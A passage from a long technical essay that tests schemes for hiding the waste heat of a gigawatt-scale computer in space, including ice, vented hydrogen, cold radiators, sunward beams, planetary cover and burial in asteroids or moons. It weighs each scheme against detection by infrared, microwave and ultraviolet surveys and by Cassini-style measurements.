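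Hydrogen is the best of these by weight, and about 90% of its advantage comes from the heat the gas absorbs as it warms after boiling. But its density is so low that seven million tonnes of liquid hydrogen take up as much space as 94 million tonnes of ice, about 100 million cubic metres, or a cube 470 metres on a side. A small icy asteroid holds that much ice, which is one reason to consider burying the machine in one.

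These figures cover only the heat from the computers. If their electricity came from a reactor as inefficient as the one in Hafemeister's example, the total heat would be 10 GW and every mass in the table would be ten times larger.

A short burst of computing is more manageable. Absorbing the heat from an hour at full power takes 11,000 tonnes of ice, about 26 times the mass of the International Space Station. But the heat stays on board, and the owner has to release it before using the ice again. Releasing one hour's heat over a year means emitting 114 kilowatts. The sensor that ToughSF considers realistic could detect that from 0.2 AU.

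A machine that ran at 114 kilowatts for a year would do the same calculation and be just as faint, with no ice and only about 1/9,000 as many chips. Storing heat therefore makes the calculation faster, and is useful only if somebody needs an answer within hours and can wait months before asking for another.

The facility could also store its heat only while an observer is looking. Hafemeister notes that a telescope on the ground can measure a satellite in low orbit for about four minutes per pass. The facility would need 720 tonnes of ice to absorb its heat for that long. Pausing the computation would be easier, though it would have to stop some minutes early because the radiators take time to cool.

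Hafemeister's practical doubt about burst reactors was that someone would eventually have to test the full-scale system in space without being noticed. A computer that relies on thousands of tonnes of ice would have the same problem.

### The hydrogen steamer

A ship that vents its coolant doesn't have to release the heat later. ToughSF's hydrogen steamer has a warm inner vessel for the crew and equipment, surrounded by a cold outer shell. Liquid hydrogen runs through pipes on the shell's inside surface, and hydrogen gas escapes through the gap between the vessel and the shell. The shell's carbon nanotube coating absorbs more than 99.9% of light, so it reflects little sunlight or laser light. The ship is a needle 3 metres wide and 2.4 kilometres long that always points at the Sun, to absorb as little sunlight as possible.

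The example ship has a mass of 2,150 tonnes, more than half of it hydrogen. When idle, it produces only 2 kilowatts of waste heat. ToughSF claims the ship could run its small engine, which uses sunlight to heat hydrogen to about 3,000 K, for 161 years.

That figure assumes each kilogram of hydrogen carries away 60 megajoules, which is possible only for heat that reaches the engine's furnace. The ship's electronics are near room temperature and can warm hydrogen only to about 300 K. Removing their 2 kilowatts takes about 0.46 grams of hydrogen per second, three times the flow ToughSF allows. The hydrogen would still last the ship about 80 years, but the facility would use up the same amount in 84 minutes.

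A heat pump could let each kilogram of hydrogen carry away more heat. In a reply to a reader, ToughSF's author suggests pumping heat from room temperature into hotter and hotter hydrogen before releasing the gas. An ideal pump that heated the gas to 700 K would cut the facility's hydrogen use from 7 million tonnes a year to about 4 million, but it would draw another 260 megawatts. Another reader proposed neon, which boils at 27 K and, when it boils, absorbs over three times as much heat per litre as hydrogen. Neon would suit a ship with little room, but per kilogram it is about as poor a heat sink as melting ice.

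### What happens to the vented gas

ToughSF expects the exhaust to be undetectable because it expands and cools to about 20 K in a very wide nozzle. Hydrogen molecules also emit very little infrared light. A reader objected that sensors near the ship's path could find the gas with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by mass.

For the facility, sunlight is a bigger problem than temperature. At 1 AU, sunlight splits a hydrogen molecule into two atoms after a few months on average, and each free atom then scatters an ultraviolet photon from the Sun about every ten minutes. The facility would vent 228 kilograms of hydrogen per second, about as much gas as a moderately active comet gives off near the Sun. After one day, only a small fraction of that hydrogen would have split, but by a rough estimate the free atoms would already scatter 100 GW of ultraviolet light. That is a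 hundred times the heat the venting was meant to hide, and the scattered light would keep increasing for months.

An observer would have to pick out this light from the faint ultraviolet glow of hydrogen drifting through the solar system, as astronomers already do when they study comets. The steamer's exhaust is about a million times thinner and would be lost in that glow, so venting could work for an idle ship even though it fails for a large computer.

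Water vapour would be no better. Ice takes up only an eighth as much room on board as hydrogen, but its vapour emits strongly in the infrared, and some would freeze into crystals that reflect sunlight.

### ATOMSS and the claim of perfect stealth

Readers of the steamer post doubted that a hull at 22 K could stay hidden against a 3 K sky. In 2018 ToughSF answered with a colder ship called ATOMSS, the Advanced Triple Observability Mode Stealth Steamer. It is 160 metres long and 10 metres wide, and 1,288 of its 1,548 tonnes are coolant. Only its rounded nose faces the Sun, where it absorbs 107 kilowatts. Insulation and a small refrigerator keep the shaded sides at 2.17 K in all three of its modes:

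- In helium mode, boiling helium cools the nose to 2.17 K as well. This uses 5 kilograms of helium per second, so the supply lasts two days. ToughSF claims that a telescope 10 metres wide could detect the ship from no more than 21 kilometres head-on or 68 kilometres from the side.
- In hydrogen mode, frozen hydrogen keeps the nose at 14 K for up to 20 days. The claimed range for the same telescope is 10,000 kilometres.
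- In warm mode, the ship uses no coolant. It unfolds radiators made of extremely thin wire and can drift indefinitely.

In helium mode the hull is at 2.17 K, colder than the 2.7 K sky, so the mode does not provide the "perfect stealth" that ToughSF says it guarantees. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, a search for signs of extraterrestrial engineering, notes that an object colder than the cosmic microwave background would appear as a negative source, a spot where the sky is too dark at every frequency. The side of ATOMSS emits about 2 milliwatts and blocks about 5 milliwatts from the sky behind it. The 3-milliwatt deficit makes it as conspicuous as a hull at 3.1 K.

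The South Pole Telescope, a 10-metre dish that maps the microwave background, can detect sources of 4.4 millijanskys at a wavelength of 2 millimetres, according to Lacki's list of surveys. At that sensitivity, it could detect the dark spot from about 8,000 kilometres, more than a hundred times the range ToughSF claims. It would have to track the ship for as long as it normally observes each patch of sky, which would be hard if the ship were moving fast. The crew could also remove the dark spot by keeping the helium at about 0.15 atmospheres, where it boils at 2.7 K.

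Sunlight reflected from the nose would reveal the ship from much farther away. If the coating absorbs 99.9% of the 107 kilowatts, it still reflects 107 watts, tens of thousands of times more than the hull emits. From a million kilometres away on the sunward side, the ship would look like a star of about magnitude 23, which large survey telescopes can detect. ToughSF estimates that a 100-megawatt radar would also find the ship from 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres away, whatever mode the ship is in. ATOMSS would still be very hard to find between planets.

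None of this scales to the facility. All the coolant on ATOMSS, warmed to 300 K, would absorb its heat for 52 minutes.

### Large, cold radiators

Of the three modes, only warm mode could last as long as a large computation, but it needs cold, very large radiators. ToughSF's earlier warship has 294 square metres of radiator, which at 208 K would shed only 28 kilowatts of the ship's 300 megawatts.

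ToughSF calculates that shedding 10 kilowatts would take 9,000 kilometres of millimetre-thick wire at 50 K, or 69,000 kilometres at 30 K. It claims that going from 50 K to 30 K cuts the range of a 10-metre telescope from 1.03 million kilometres to 25,300. But ToughSF's own equation gives about 800,000 kilometres at 30 K, so somebody seems to have lost a factor of a thousand under the square root. The extra 60,000 kilometres of wire shortens the range by less than a quarter. (The equation also underestimates every range, for the reasons given earlier.)

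For ATOMSS, ToughSF proposes 23 billion kilometres of wire, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, at 15 K. A reader named Eth pointed out that the wires would have to stay in the ship's shadow. The full shadow of a hull 10 metres wide is a cone about a kilometre long, and no amount of wire inside it can emit more heat than a black surface covering the cone. At 15 K, that surface would emit about 50 watts, while the ship has to shed 107 kilowatts.

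If the wires spread out into the sunlight instead, they have a combined silhouette of 23 square kilometres and catch up to 32 gigawatts. ToughSF estimated 8 kilowatts. Even if every wire pointed straight at the Sun, they would catch about 100 megawatts, because the Sun is half a degree wide and some of its light would still hit their sides.

The example facility faces the same problem on a larger scale. A radiator at temperature T also absorbs radiation from the sky at T₀ = 2.7 K, so the area it needs to shed power P is

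A = P / (σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)).

The correction for the sky is negligible at 30 K but adds about 27% to the area at 4 K. The areas in the table are for 1 GW and one emitting face, so panels that emit from both sides could be half as large.

| Radiator temperature | Area | Side of a square | Sunlight at 1 AU if face-on | Detection range in existing all-sky surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.2 km² | 1.5 km | 3 GW | 3.2 AU (WISE, 12 micrometres) |
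| 100 K | 176 km² | 13 km | 240 GW | 1.3 AU (WISE, 22 micrometres) |
| 30 K | 21,800 km² | 148 km | 30,000 GW | 0.3 AU (AKARI, 90 micrometres) |
| 4 K | 88 million km² | 9,400 km | 120 million GW | 2.4 AU (Planck, 1.4 millimetres) |

The ranges come from sensitivities that Lacki lists for three space telescopes. WISE and AKARI surveyed the sky in infrared, and Planck mapped the microwave background. The ranges assume that observers know or guess the facility's path well enough to combine images along it.

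All four radiators emit the same gigawatt, but the colder ones emit it at longer wavelengths. Cooling the facility makes it harder to find down to around 30 K, because the light moves out of the bands that astronomers observe most deeply and into bands where existing surveys are shallow. Further cooling moves the light into the microwave band, where cosmologists have built extremely sensitive instruments, so the detection range grows again. In the small part of the sky that the South Pole Telescope has surveyed, the 4 K version would be detectable from almost 12 AU. Lacki found a similar gap in searches for artificial galaxies, which had covered temperatures near that of the microwave background and from 100 to 600 K, but not the tens of kelvins in between.

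The gap exists because few people have needed a deep far-infrared survey of the whole sky. An opponent who suspected there was a cold computer could build a telescope to carry out that survey.

Colder radiators let an engine recover more of the computers' heat as electricity. With chips at 300 K and radiators at 30 K, an ideal engine would recover 90%, leaving 100 megawatts to radiate. The more realistic efficiency formula used earlier gives 68%. The ideal engine would cut the detection range to about a third and the radiator area to a tenth.

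### Keeping sunlight off

Near the Earth, sunlight would overwhelm these savings. A radiator at 30 K emits 0.046 watts per square metre, but direct sunlight delivers 30,000 times as much. Even if the radiator were turned edge-on, grazing sunlight would still keep it at about 70 K.

The owner therefore needs a sunshade. If the 30 K radiator emits from both sides, it can be a square 104 kilometres on a side. A shade along the sunward edge has to be almost a kilometre high to keep the radiator's far edge dark. It would cover about 100 square kilometres and intercept 140 GW of sunlight. Even if it reflected 98% of this, it would absorb almost 3 GW and radiate it as heat, which is nearly three times the 1 GW the owner is trying to hide.

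At 4 K, even a perfect shade would not be enough, because zodiacal dust shines on the radiator from all sides. At the lowest dust brightness that Mainzer and colleagues estimate, a black surface would absorb about 5 microwatts per square metre, while the radiator can shed only 11.

The power that the shade intercepts falls with the cube of its distance from the Sun, because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance and the shade doesn't need to be as tall when the Sun looks smaller. At 30 AU, the distance of Neptune, the shade for the 30 K radiator would intercept about 5 MW instead of 140 GW. A large computer with cold radiators is therefore much more plausible in the outer solar system, if it has a power source that doesn't depend on sunlight.

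### Just above the background

The extreme case is a radiator so large that it is almost as cold as the sky. Lacki imagines an advanced society surrounding its whole galaxy with an opaque screen of artificial dust, which Lacki calls a "blackbox". The society would spread the waste heat of all its stars over the screen to get as much work and computing as possible out of the starlight.

If a surface absorbs power L₀ from the microwave background and has to shed an additional power L, its temperature exceeds the background's by approximately

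ΔT = T₀ L / 4L₀,

as long as L is much smaller than L₀. Doubling the area doubles L₀ and halves the temperature difference. But there is then twice as much surface at half the excess, so the total signal is the same. Lacki concludes that infrared surveys would miss such a galaxy completely, while microwave surveys would find it easily, because their purpose is to detect small differences in the temperature of the sky.

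Lacki looked for blackboxes in Planck's catalogue of compact sources. Nine sources had roughly the right ratio of brightness at 100 and 217 gigahertz. Eight were dust clouds, a star cluster, a dusty star and galaxies with intense star formation. The ninth was too faint at 143 gigahertz to match a blackbox. The search would have found about 3 million galaxies if somebody had enclosed them, so Lacki estimates that fewer than one galaxy in 810,000 is a blackbox.

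A large cold surface might still be able to hide, because the microwave background varies by a few dozen millionths of a degree from place to place. If an observer can see the radiator as more than a point, it could pass for one of these variations as long as it is no more than that much warmer than the sky. To be only 50 millionths of a degree warmer, the example facility would need a radiator about 2 million kilometres across, one and a half times as wide as the Sun.

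A cold radiator can be light for its area. Lacki proposes making the screen from tiny wire antennas, because a thin wire absorbs and emits long wavelengths much better for its mass than a solid grain. Near 3 K, a screen of aluminium wires needs about 4 milligrams per square metre. At that density, the facility's 4 K radiator would weigh roughly 350,000 tonnes, a twentieth of the hydrogen the facility would otherwise boil off in a year. With ideal carbon nanotubes, the radiator might weigh 10,000 tonnes.

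The owner would still have to carry heat from the chips to every part of a sheet 9,400 kilometres wide, or spread the chips across it. Lacki suggests the second option, with a microscopic computer attached to each antenna. A signal would take about 30 milliseconds to cross the sheet. The wires would also scatter radar at the wavelengths they absorb, like the foil strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar.

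### Stars that go dark

A radiator large enough to be cold also blocks more of the stars behind it, which observers could notice. Readers raised this against ATOMSS, and ToughSF dismissed it, saying the star would be hidden for only microseconds, but a hull 10 metres wide moving at 10 kilometres per second would take a millisecond to pass. A better defence, which Eth recalled from an earlier discussion, is that light bends around small objects, so the ship's shadow fades out after a few hundred thousand kilometres.

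This doesn't protect the facility. At 1 AU, anything wider than a few hundred metres casts a distinct shadow in visible light, and even the 300 K radiator is 1.5 kilometres wide. Suppose an observer 1 AU away continuously watches 2 million stars spread evenly over the sky, and the line of sight to the facility sweeps through a full circle each year. If the radiator is face-on, the observer can expect the following:

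- The 300 K radiator covers a star about once a century, for a twentieth of a second.
- The 30 K radiator covers about one star a year, for five seconds.
- The 4 K radiator covers about 60 stars a year, for up to five minutes each.

Astronomers could work out an orbit from 60 successive dips in starlight along a smooth path, though a single dip in one star's brightness would prove little. A reader of the blog ToughSF pointed out that in 2017, astronomers using ground-based telescopes watched a body a few tens of kilometres wide, beyond Pluto, pass in front of a star. The blog's author replied that the astronomers already knew the body's orbit and still missed it on their first two attempts.

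Lacki's wires would largely avoid this problem because they are much thinner than the wavelengths they emit. At 4 milligrams per square metre, aluminium wires would cover only about 1% of the sheet, so the sheet would dim a star behind it by about 1% and catch about 1% of the sunlight that a solid panel does. At 1 AU, that is still about 14 watts per square metre, a million times more than the sheet can shed at 4 K.

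## Using the Sun, a planet or an asteroid as cover

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight warms the coldest radiators too much for them to work. An owner could instead try sending the heat toward the Sun, where few telescopes can look. A planet or moon could also absorb the heat, and a large asteroid could hold the whole machine. In each case, the observer no longer has a dark, empty sky to compare the facility with. The figures for the example facility below are our own calculations unless we name a source.

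### Why a cool radiator cannot shine on the Sun

Ideally, the heat would land on the Sun's disc and nowhere else. By the etendue limit, the facility would need an aperture of about 100,000 square kilometres to do this from 1 AU, roughly the area of Iceland. Size is not the main obstacle, though. Light can travel the same path backwards, so if every ray from the radiator ends on the Sun, every ray that reaches the radiator through the optics comes from the Sun. The radiator is then as strongly lit as if it lay against the Sun's surface. If its area is a and the Sun's surface temperature is T☉ = 5,772 K, the heat it loses is

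P = σa(T⁴ − T☉⁴).

This is negative for any radiator cooler than the Sun. The facility's radiator would emit 1 GW and take in 137,000 GW.

This result follows from the second law of thermodynamics. If the radiator lost heat on balance, heat would flow from a body at 300 K to one at 5,772 K without any work. Different lenses or mirrors change a, but they can't change the direction of the net heat flow. A colour filter doesn't help either, because a hotter blackbody is brighter at every wavelength. Even at 10 micrometres, the Sun's surface is more than 400 times as bright as a surface at 300 K.

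The second law doesn't require that light be able to retrace its path, which leaves a loophole. Light can do so in ordinary materials, a property known as reciprocity. *Drifting Electrons* (2021) explains that reciprocity is also why a surface absorbs exactly as well as it emits at each wavelength and angle. Some materials in a magnetic field aren't reciprocal. Wright describes a three-port optical circulator that exploits this. Light entering port A leaves through B, light entering B leaves through C, and light entering C leaves through A.

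Physicists want circulators for solar power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017) describes a design in which sunlight heats an absorber, and a circulator sends the absorber's thermal radiation to a second absorber instead of back to the Sun. An infinite chain of such stages could turn 93.3% of the sunlight into work.

The facility's owner could point port A at the Sun and port B at the empty sky behind the facility, and put the radiator at port C. The radiator's heat would go to the Sun, sunlight would pass through to the sky, and only the sky's faint glow would reach the radiator. The second law allows this because the heat flowing from the Sun to the sky creates far more entropy than the radiator's heat loses by moving to the hotter Sun.

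But the circulator would have to pass 137,000 GW of sunlight. If it absorbed one part in 100,000, it would take in 1.4 GW, more than the heat it was supposed to hide. Existing designs fall far short of what is needed. *Perfect Heat Rectification and Circulation with Nonreciprocal Radiative Surfaces* (2025) notes that one of the best broadband emitters of this kind produces the effect for only one of the two polarisations of light.

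### A wider beam toward the Sun

A cone wider than the Sun's disc also takes in cold sky, so an ordinary radiator can lose heat on balance. Suppose the cone has half-angle θ and is centred on the Sun, and the radiator emits infrared light like a blackbody but absorbs only a share α of the sunlight. Each square metre of aperture then sheds

q = σT⁴ sin²θ − αS,

where S is 1,360 watts per square metre at 1 AU. For q to be positive, the beam must satisfy

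sin²θ > αS / σT⁴.

White paint can absorb as little as 10% of sunlight and still emit well at 300 K, because most sunlight has wavelengths shorter than 4 micrometres and nearly all the paint's own emission is at longer wavelengths. With α = 0.1, the half-angle must exceed 33 degrees. A perfect filter that admitted only wavelengths beyond 4 micrometres would still let in 1% of the sunlight, which would reduce the minimum half-angle to 10 degrees.

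At the minimum angle, the radiator emits only as much heat as it absorbs. With a half-angle of 45 degrees and 10% absorption, each square metre sheds a net 94 watts, so the facility needs an aperture of 10.7 square kilometres, or a square 3.3 kilometres on a side.

A surface at 1,000 K can use a much narrower cone, with a minimum half-angle of just under 3 degrees. But it needs the heat pump described earlier, which adds at least 2.3 joules for every joule moved and brings the beam to 3.3 GW. With a half-angle of 5 degrees, the aperture is 11.3 square kilometres, slightly larger than without the pump.

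The facility's other directional radiators can't hide the heat from its solar panels. The panels face the Sun anyway, so if the owner insulates their backs, all their heat leaves on the sunward side, although they then run at about 90 °C. But bare panels emit into the whole sunward half of the sky, which contains every other point on the facility's orbit. If the facility shares the Earth's orbit, the panels' warm side would always be visible from the Earth. To hide it, the owner would need optics that narrowed the panels' emission too, or would have to replace the panels with a reactor.

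### Which sensors the glare blinds

A sunward beam works well against telescopes on the same orbit. The Sun, the facility and the telescope form a triangle with two equal sides, so the angle between the Sun and the telescope, as seen from the facility, equals the angle between the Sun and the facility, as seen from the telescope. A telescope therefore enters the 45-degree beam only when the facility appears within 45 degrees of the Sun. NEO Surveyor is designed to look no closer to the Sun than 45 degrees, and JWST no closer than 85, so neither would see the hot side.

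Asteroid hunters already struggle to spot objects coming from the direction of the Sun. The 20-metre asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 came from that direction, and nobody had seen it approach.

Glare limits only some telescopes, though. Solar observatories watch the sky right beside the Sun by blocking its disc, and an opponent could build an infrared telescope that did the same. Visible light would be enough to find the 300 K version, because the white aperture would reflect about 13 GW of visible sunlight back into the beam.

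Observers farther from the Sun mostly see the back of the machine. If insulation keeps that side at 50 K, it emits about 4 MW. The sensor that ToughSF considers realistic could detect this from 2.3 AU when viewing the back face-on. That range is long enough for an observer near Mars but too short for one at Jupiter.

The main weakness is sensors closer to the Sun, which can look outward with the Sun behind them. Any sensor orbiting in the same plane within 0.71 AU of the Sun, such as one on Mercury's orbit, is always inside the 45-degree beam. A sensor would have to orbit within 0.09 AU to stay inside the 5-degree beam, but one on Mercury's orbit would still pass between the Sun and the facility every 116 days and spend about five days in the beam. During those days, the facility would look well over a thousand times brighter than if it radiated evenly in all directions. A few small spacecraft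 in the inner solar system would be enough to detect a facility using either beam.

### Radiating down onto a planet

The formula for the Sun's disc also applies to a planet, but most planets are cooler than the radiator, so the heat flows the right way. From low orbit, a planet of radius R fills a cone whose half-angle ρ is given by sin ρ = R/(R + h), where h is the height of the orbit. A panel that sends all its heat into that cone loses

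q = σ(T⁴ − T_P⁴) sin²ρ,

where T_P is the temperature at which the planet radiates.

For the Earth, T_P is about 253 K. At a height of 500 kilometres, a panel at 300 K emits 395 watts per square metre toward the Earth and absorbs 200, so it sheds a net 195. Sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground would reduce that by up to 30 watts during the day, even if the panel were painted white. To shed a gigawatt at night, the facility would need 5.1 square kilometres of panel, a square 2.3 kilometres on a side.

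Anybody underneath would see it without infrared equipment. It would look half as wide as the Moon, cross the sky in minutes, block the stars behind it, and shine in sunlight after dusk.

The facility is much harder to pick out from above. A satellite looking down sees it against the Earth, so the third premise of the no-stealth argument, the 3 K background, no longer holds. A surface at 253 K emits as much heat as the average patch of Earth behind it, and at that temperature the facility could radiate its entire gigawatt upward from 4.3 square kilometres, at least at night. The match would be intermittent because clouds and deserts differ from the average by tens of degrees. A satellite off to the side would still see the facility against the dark sky.

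An astronomer on another planet would have even more trouble, because the Earth emits about 100 million times as much infrared light as the facility and, from 1 AU away, the Earth spans only about six of NEO Surveyor's pixels. Low orbit would therefore hide the facility well from distant observers, although people on the ground could easily detect it.

This suggests using a planet or moon that nobody lives on. The Earth's Moon is an awkward choice because its surface becomes so hot. *Conceptual Design of a Lunar Base Thermal Control System*, a late-1980s study by Simonsen, DeBarro and Farmer, gives temperatures near the equator of 374 K at noon and 120 K at night. Close above the surface, a 300 K panel facing down would lose about 447 watts per square metre on the night side but gain 650 on the noon side. An orbiting facility would pass between these two conditions every couple of hours.

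Designers of lunar bases have the same difficulty on the ground. *Thermal control systems for low-temperature heat rejection on a lunar base* calls ordinary radiators impractical because the surface reaches 400 K, and proposes a heat pump instead. In Simonsen's design for a site near the equator, the pump needs up to 50 kilowatts to remove 95 kilowatts of heat, so the total heat to reject rises to as much as 145 kilowatts. A base at the South Pole could use horizontal radiators without a pump.

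Moons in the outer solar system stay cold all day, so a facility orbiting one could use it as a huge cold radiator, of a size the owner could hardly afford to build. Most of the surface of Enceladus, Saturn's icy moon, is at about 70 K. From 100 kilometres up, a flat panel facing down would deliver half of its heat to a circle 100 kilometres in radius, an average of 16 milliwatts per square metre. This would warm the ice there by about 0.2 degrees, and by less as the facility moved along its orbit.

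The moon would not absorb all the infrared light, however. If the ice reflected 5% of it, 50 MW would bounce back into space at around 10 micrometres, where a surface at 70 K emits almost nothing. A nearby spacecraft would probably detect this reflected light before it detected the warming.

A planet or moon with an atmosphere offers even better cooling, because premise 2, that heat can only leave as radiation, doesn't hold there. Saturn's moon Titan has a nitrogen atmosphere that is denser than the Earth's and has a temperature of about 94 K. A computer on the ground there could cool itself with fans. A gigawatt spread over the whole moon would warm it by less than 0.0001 degrees, so observers would have to look for the warm air near the site.

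In the thread that morr...@gmail.com started, Mikkel Haaheim argued that a ship doesn't need a planet for cover and could hide its exhaust behind a very thin shield several hundred metres wide. That might work for a short burn, but a shield that absorbed a large share of a gigawatt for years would heat up and glow on the far side. A shield that reflected the heat would just be a directional radiator.

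### How much heat an asteroid can hold

An owner who buries the facility has to hide only any heat that reaches the surface. The computers release 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules a year. Warming a cubic metre of solid rock by one degree takes about 2 million joules, so a rocky asteroid one kilometre across would warm by 30 degrees a year if the heat spread evenly through it.

Larger bodies would barely warm. The table shows how fast the interior would warm at first, and how much warmer the surface would become if the facility ran until the surface radiated heat as fast as the facility produced it. It assumes starting surface temperatures of 170 K, typical of the asteroid belt, or 70 K for Enceladus.

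| Body | Warming of the interior per year | Extra heat at the surface | Eventual warming of the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, 1 km across | 30 K | 320 W/m² | 110 K |
| Rock, 10 km across | 0.03 K | 3.2 W/m² | 2.8 K |
| Rock, 200 km across | 0.000004 K | 8 mW/m² | 0.007 K |
| Enceladus, 504 km across | 0.0000002 K | 1.3 mW/m² | 0.02 K |

A small asteroid is therefore a poor hiding place for long computations. At 170 K, the one-kilometre rock emits about 0.15 GW, and the facility would make it roughly eight times brighter. The rock 200 kilometres across re-emits about 6,000 GW of absorbed sunlight, so one more gigawatt would be too small to distinguish given the uncertainty about its size and colour.

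An icy body one kilometre across could absorb almost five years of the facility's heat while warming to its melting point, and another five years' worth by melting. But the water would have to stay inside, because if it escaped through cracks, it would form a cloud of vapour like a comet's.

### Getting the heat into the rock

These figures assume that the heat spreads evenly, but it would not do so on its own. If a spherical chamber of radius r is ΔT degrees hotter than distant rock with thermal conductivity k, the steady flow of heat out of it is

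P = 4πkrΔT.

Solid rock has a thermal conductivity, k, of about 2.5 watts per metre per kelvin. A chamber 100 metres in radius and 200 degrees hotter than the surrounding rock would steadily shed only 0.6 MW. The flow is higher at first, while the nearby rock is still cold, but it falls to about 6 MW after one year. Shedding a gigawatt steadily would take a chamber 160 kilometres in radius.

Loose soil is a far worse conductor. Simonsen and colleagues give the conductivity of lunar soil as about 0.004 watts per metre per kelvin, and at that value the same chamber would shed one kilowatt. They calculated that a crew module with a heat load of 25 kilowatts, under a metal roof and two metres of soil, would lose at most 0.17 kilowatts through the roof and soil. They also considered storing the base's heat in the soil, but warned that this might need extremely large areas of contact.

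Other studies of lunar soil point the same way:

- Sverdrup Technology's *Analysis of lunar regolith thermal energy storage* calculates that a molten ball of soil less than five metres across would keep a partly molten core through a two-week lunar night.
- *Global regolith thermophysical properties of the Moon* (2017) models a warm rock half buried in soil at night. The rock warms the surface around it by more than one degree only out to 0.8 times its own radius.
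- *Ensuring Uninterrupted Power Supply to Lunar Installations Through an Organic Rankine Cycle* (2019) uses soil a few metres down as a source of heat for a night-time generator, and still gets rid of the generator's waste heat with a radiator on the surface.

A patent application, *Extraplanetary Heat Exchanger* (2022), nevertheless proposes cooling a habitat through pipes buried one to three feet deep. It doesn't specify how much heat the soil could absorb. With Simonsen's conductivity, two feet of soil between pipes at 300 K and a surface at 120 K would conduct 1.2 watts per square metre, about 1/400 of what a bare radiator sheds. The example facility would need 850 square kilometres of buried pipework, which would work less well during the day.

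The best practical evidence comes from Camp Century, a base with its own nuclear reactor that the US Army ran inside the Greenland ice sheet around 1960. *Development of Glacier Subsurface Water Supply and Sewage Systems* (Rodriguez, 1963) describes how engineers made drinking water there by sending steam down a shaft and pumping out the meltwater. After one summer, a test well had become a bell-shaped cave 20 metres wide. Rodriguez concluded that such wells could absorb waste heat from reactors.

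These wells work because the ice melts and the engineers remove the water. The surrounding ice conducts little heat away. When the team stopped pumping in October 1960, the well held more than five metres of water. Eleven months later, almost three metres was still liquid, although the ice sheet was at about −25 °C. The steam generator in an earlier test delivered about 230 kilowatts, and the example facility would need more than 4,000 times that capacity.

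In solid rock, the owner would have to distribute the heat through closely spaced pipes, because heat spreads only about 14 metres through rock in five years. Storing five years of the facility's heat with a temperature rise of 100 degrees takes 0.8 cubic kilometres of rock. With boreholes 10 metres apart, that requires about 7,900 kilometres of pipe, with each metre delivering 127 watts. The pipes would have to be about 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock. That is manageable in the asteroid belt but not in an asteroid near the Earth, where the interior is already at around 270 K.

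Slow conduction then becomes an advantage. Heat takes roughly L² divided by the rock's diffusivity, about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, to cross a distance L. Crossing 100 metres takes about 250 years. If the heated block lies at least 100 metres below the surface of a large asteroid, most of the heat will reach the surface generations after the computation ends. None of the other methods discussed so far could hide a gigawatt for five years from observers in every direction.

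The power supply would add to the heat the rock has to absorb. A buried facility can't use solar panels without exposing them, and a 20% efficient reactor would bring the total to 5 GW. Absorbing that much would take about 40,000 kilometres of boreholes, and the reactor would split roughly two tonnes of uranium a year. If the holes were 20 centimetres wide, drilling them would leave over a million cubic metres of debris, and the drilling equipment would give off heat before the computers started.

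### How well observers can find heat inside a moon

Planetary scientists have spent two decades looking for internal heat on Enceladus, where Saturn's tides warm the interior and keep an ocean liquid under the ice. Their experience shows that detecting such heat depends heavily on whether it is concentrated.

Enceladus's heat leaks out through long fissures at the south pole, and NASA's Cassini spacecraft found it soon after arriving. *A 1-D evolutionary model for icy satellites, applied to Enceladus* (2015) reports that one fissure is about 9 metres wide and at about 197 K, while the moon as a whole is at around 70 K. Each square metre of the fissure therefore emits about 60 times as much heat as a square metre of the ordinary surface. The example facility would need a crack 1,300 kilometres long to release its heat at the same width and temperature.

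The total was uncertain even for such an obvious source. The first estimate of the south pole's output was 5.8 GW, and a later one, based on better data, was 15.8 GW. An extra gigawatt would have been well within the 10 GW difference between them.

Enceladus' north pole has no warm fissures, and its heat went unrecognised for much longer. In *Endogenic heat at Enceladus' north pole*, Miles, Howett and colleagues (2025) used measurements Cassini made in July 2005, when the pole had been dark for ten years. They averaged 110 spectra to get a temperature of 38 K, about 7 degrees warmer than heat stored from the previous summer could explain. A heat flow of 46 milliwatts per square metre from below would account for the difference. Over the whole north polar region, that amounts to 1.7 GW.

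The ice might instead have held its summer warmth unusually well. Miles and colleagues ruled this out with a second set of measurements from October 2015, after the Sun had returned, because such ice would have been colder in summer than Cassini found it. They needed both seasons to separate internal heat from stored sunlight, which Miles said only Cassini's extended missions had made possible (University of Oxford, 2025).

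The facility would be easier to miss. Its heat would amount to 27 milliwatts per square metre if spread over the same polar region, somewhat more than half of what Miles and colleagues found. If spread over the entire moon, it would amount to 1.3 milliwatts per square metre, well within their margin of error of 4. They put the moon's total heat loss at no more than 54 GW, but estimates of the heat its tides produce are uncertain by more than 100%, so nobody could detect one additional gigawatt from the total.

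Putting the machine in the ocean could also avoid the need for boreholes, since moving water would carry its heat away. Even if the ocean were only 10 kilometres deep, a gigawatt would warm it by about a millionth of a degree per year. But the machine would have to get through the ice above, which is 20 to 23 kilometres thick at the north pole, according to Miles and colleagues.

The choice of body also matters because extra heat is easier to detect on a cold surface. Miles and colleagues calculate that 50 milliwatts per square metre raises a surface at 30 K by 6 degrees but one at 60 K by only 1 degree. On an asteroid at 170 K, the same heat would add less than 0.05 degrees. An owner who spreads heat over a natural surface should therefore prefer a warm, sunlit one and avoid poles in winter darkness.

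Better instruments would narrow these margins. *Tailoring Infra-Red Filters for Global Mapping of Enceladus' Thermal Environment* (2026) proposes mapping Enceladus in finer detail than Cassini's 25 kilometres and at more times of day, with special attention to the south pole on winter nights. Such a survey could expose a buried computer whose heat came out in one place. But a spacecraft would have to visit the right body, out of hundreds of moons and many thousands of large asteroids.

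## Laboratory and flight tests of thermal concealment

Nobody is known to have tried hiding a large computer in space. But engineers have built small versions of several things that would be needed to do it, including surfaces that emit heat only at chosen wavelengths or in chosen directions, and a shield that keeps one side of a spacecraft extremely cold. The figures below for the example facility are scaled up from these results.

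### A coating for satellites

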